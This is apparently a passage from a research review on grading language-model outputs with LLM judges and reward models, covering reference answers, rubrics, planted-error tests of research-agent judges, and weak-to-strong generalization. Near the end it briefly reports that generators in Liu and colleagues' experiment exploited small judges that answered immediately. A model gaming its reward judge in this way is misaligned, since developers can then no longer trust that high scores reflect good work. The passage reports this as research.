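Without a reference, every judge did much worse on questions it couldn't answer. This is better evidence than the similar gap Lin and colleagues reported, because every pair here has one right and one wrong response, so differences in the share of right answers can't explain the gap. An expert reference removed most of the gap for GPT-4o and nearly all of it for Llama on those same questions, so the main problem must have been that the judges didn't have the answer, though the questions may also be harder to grade for other reasons.

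A judge's own answer was no substitute for a reference answer, because comparing a response with a wrong answer can easily lead the judge to reject a correct one. When GPT-4o used its own answers, its agreement with the experts rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly, but fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it had answered incorrectly.

The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference across all five judges, using questions that GPT-4o could answer. On the questions that the judge itself couldn't answer, average agreement was 0.22 with no reference, 0.52 with a GPT-4o answer that people had checked, and 0.57 with an expert's answer. Over all the questions in this comparison, a subtly wrong reference lowered agreement from 0.46 to 0.21. Checking is therefore essential, even when a benchmark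 supplies the references. Of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers that came with the existing benchmark, 15 were wrong or reached the right result by faulty reasoning.

These results separate knowledge from reading better than most of the evidence on reward models. With the correct answer in front of it, a judge mainly has to work out whether a response says the same thing. A 7B judge with an expert reference could grade better than GPT-4o without one, so a judge doesn't need to store the knowledge itself. Differences in reading remained, though. On questions they couldn't answer, the judges' agreement with the experts ranged from 0.56 to 0.92 even with the reference, and the lowest score belonged to a 34B model. (Each judge failed different questions, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.)

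That study did not involve training a generator, but Gunjal and colleagues' experiment suggests that the benefit carries over to training, since a reference answer alone raised the HealthBench score from 23.9 to 31.7. References work best for questions with one right answer. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal exam answers, points out that a good answer may differ from the reference. It concludes that task-specific rubrics do the most to improve agreement between automatic and human graders.

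A judge may fail to use relevant information even when it has it. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on the work of research agents, which are language models that search for sources and write a report. The researchers planted one error in a copy of the agent's work, such as a misread source, and a judge passed if it scored the original higher than the copy. The best pass rates were 46% for errors in reasoning, 55% for errors in the use of tools and 48% for errors in the final report. Qwen3-8B's were 1%, 4% and 15%. Giving both versions the same score counted as a failure, so the judges may have noticed some errors without lowering the score. Still, for errors in handling sources, much of the evidence was in the record that the judge had read, and judges were particularly weak at checking claims against evidence.

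### Weak labelers and strong readers

A reward model can also gain understanding from the labels it is trained on. Labeling the training pairs is a separate job from reading new text, so a reward model can in principle become a better judge than the person or model that labeled its data.

Suppose a weak labeler picks the better of two responses 70% of the time. If its mistakes are random, a reward model that learns the general pattern in the labels will score the better response 0.85 points higher under the Bradley–Terry formula, and so rank every pair correctly. If the labeler is instead wrong only when a fluent false response is paired with a hesitant true one, the labels are still 70% accurate, but a reward model that fits them will also score the false responses higher.

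*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) is the best-known test of this idea. Researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned strong models, up to GPT-4, on labels from much weaker ones, some of them at about the level of GPT-2. The strong models usually did better than the models that had labeled their data. To measure how much better, the researchers used the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with true labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

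If the weak model is right 60% of the time, for example, and the strong model reaches 65% with the weak model's labels and 80% with true labels, the strong model has recovered a quarter of the gap between 60% and 80%.

The tasks were language datasets, chess puzzles and reward modelling on pairs of ChatGPT responses. The method worked worst on reward modelling, where the strong models recovered only a small part of the gap. They did better after extra training on the text of the conversations, without preference labels. The researchers measured the reward models' accuracy on fixed data but did not use them to train generators.

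*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains some of the limits by deriving bounds on the strong model's errors. It finds that the main constraint is the weak model, whose labels must be fairly accurate on new examples and whose confidence must match how often it is right. If the strong model trains for too long, it also learns the weak model's mistakes. Under certain assumptions, the strong model outperforms the weak one by at least as much as the two disagree, so a strong model that merely copies the weak one gains nothing. This is consistent with Goel and colleagues' finding that strong models gained more from weak ones that made different mistakes.

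These results are not evidence that a reward model can work with less understanding than the generator, because the model that reads the text is strong and only the labeler is weak. Liu and colleagues' experiment had the opposite arrangement, with labels from a 120B model and judges of 14B or less, and generators still exploited the judges that answered immediately.

### Which aids need a stronger source

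Reference answers most clearly need a stronger source, because a judge's own answer makes its verdicts worse on the questions where it needs help. The source can be a person or another model, as long as somebody checks the answer. Reasoning depends less on a stronger source. A judge's own reasoning improves its verdicts on fixed responses, but in training, the gold score kept rising only with judges that had imitated a stronger model's reasoning, and those judges apparently inherited that model's blind spot. Rubrics help the most without outside help, if the gains Gunjal and colleagues report are real. Training on weak labels requires a strong reward model, though not a stronger labeler, so it can't help a developer who wants a small reward model.

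Having a stronger model write a rubric or reference answer can still save a lot of computing. Gunjal and colleagues' generator wrote 16 responses at a time to each prompt, and a smaller judge scored them all with the same rubric, so the stronger model had to run only once per prompt. But because a rubric or reference answer is written before the generator responds, it can only give the judge facts about the question, and the judge still has to understand each response.
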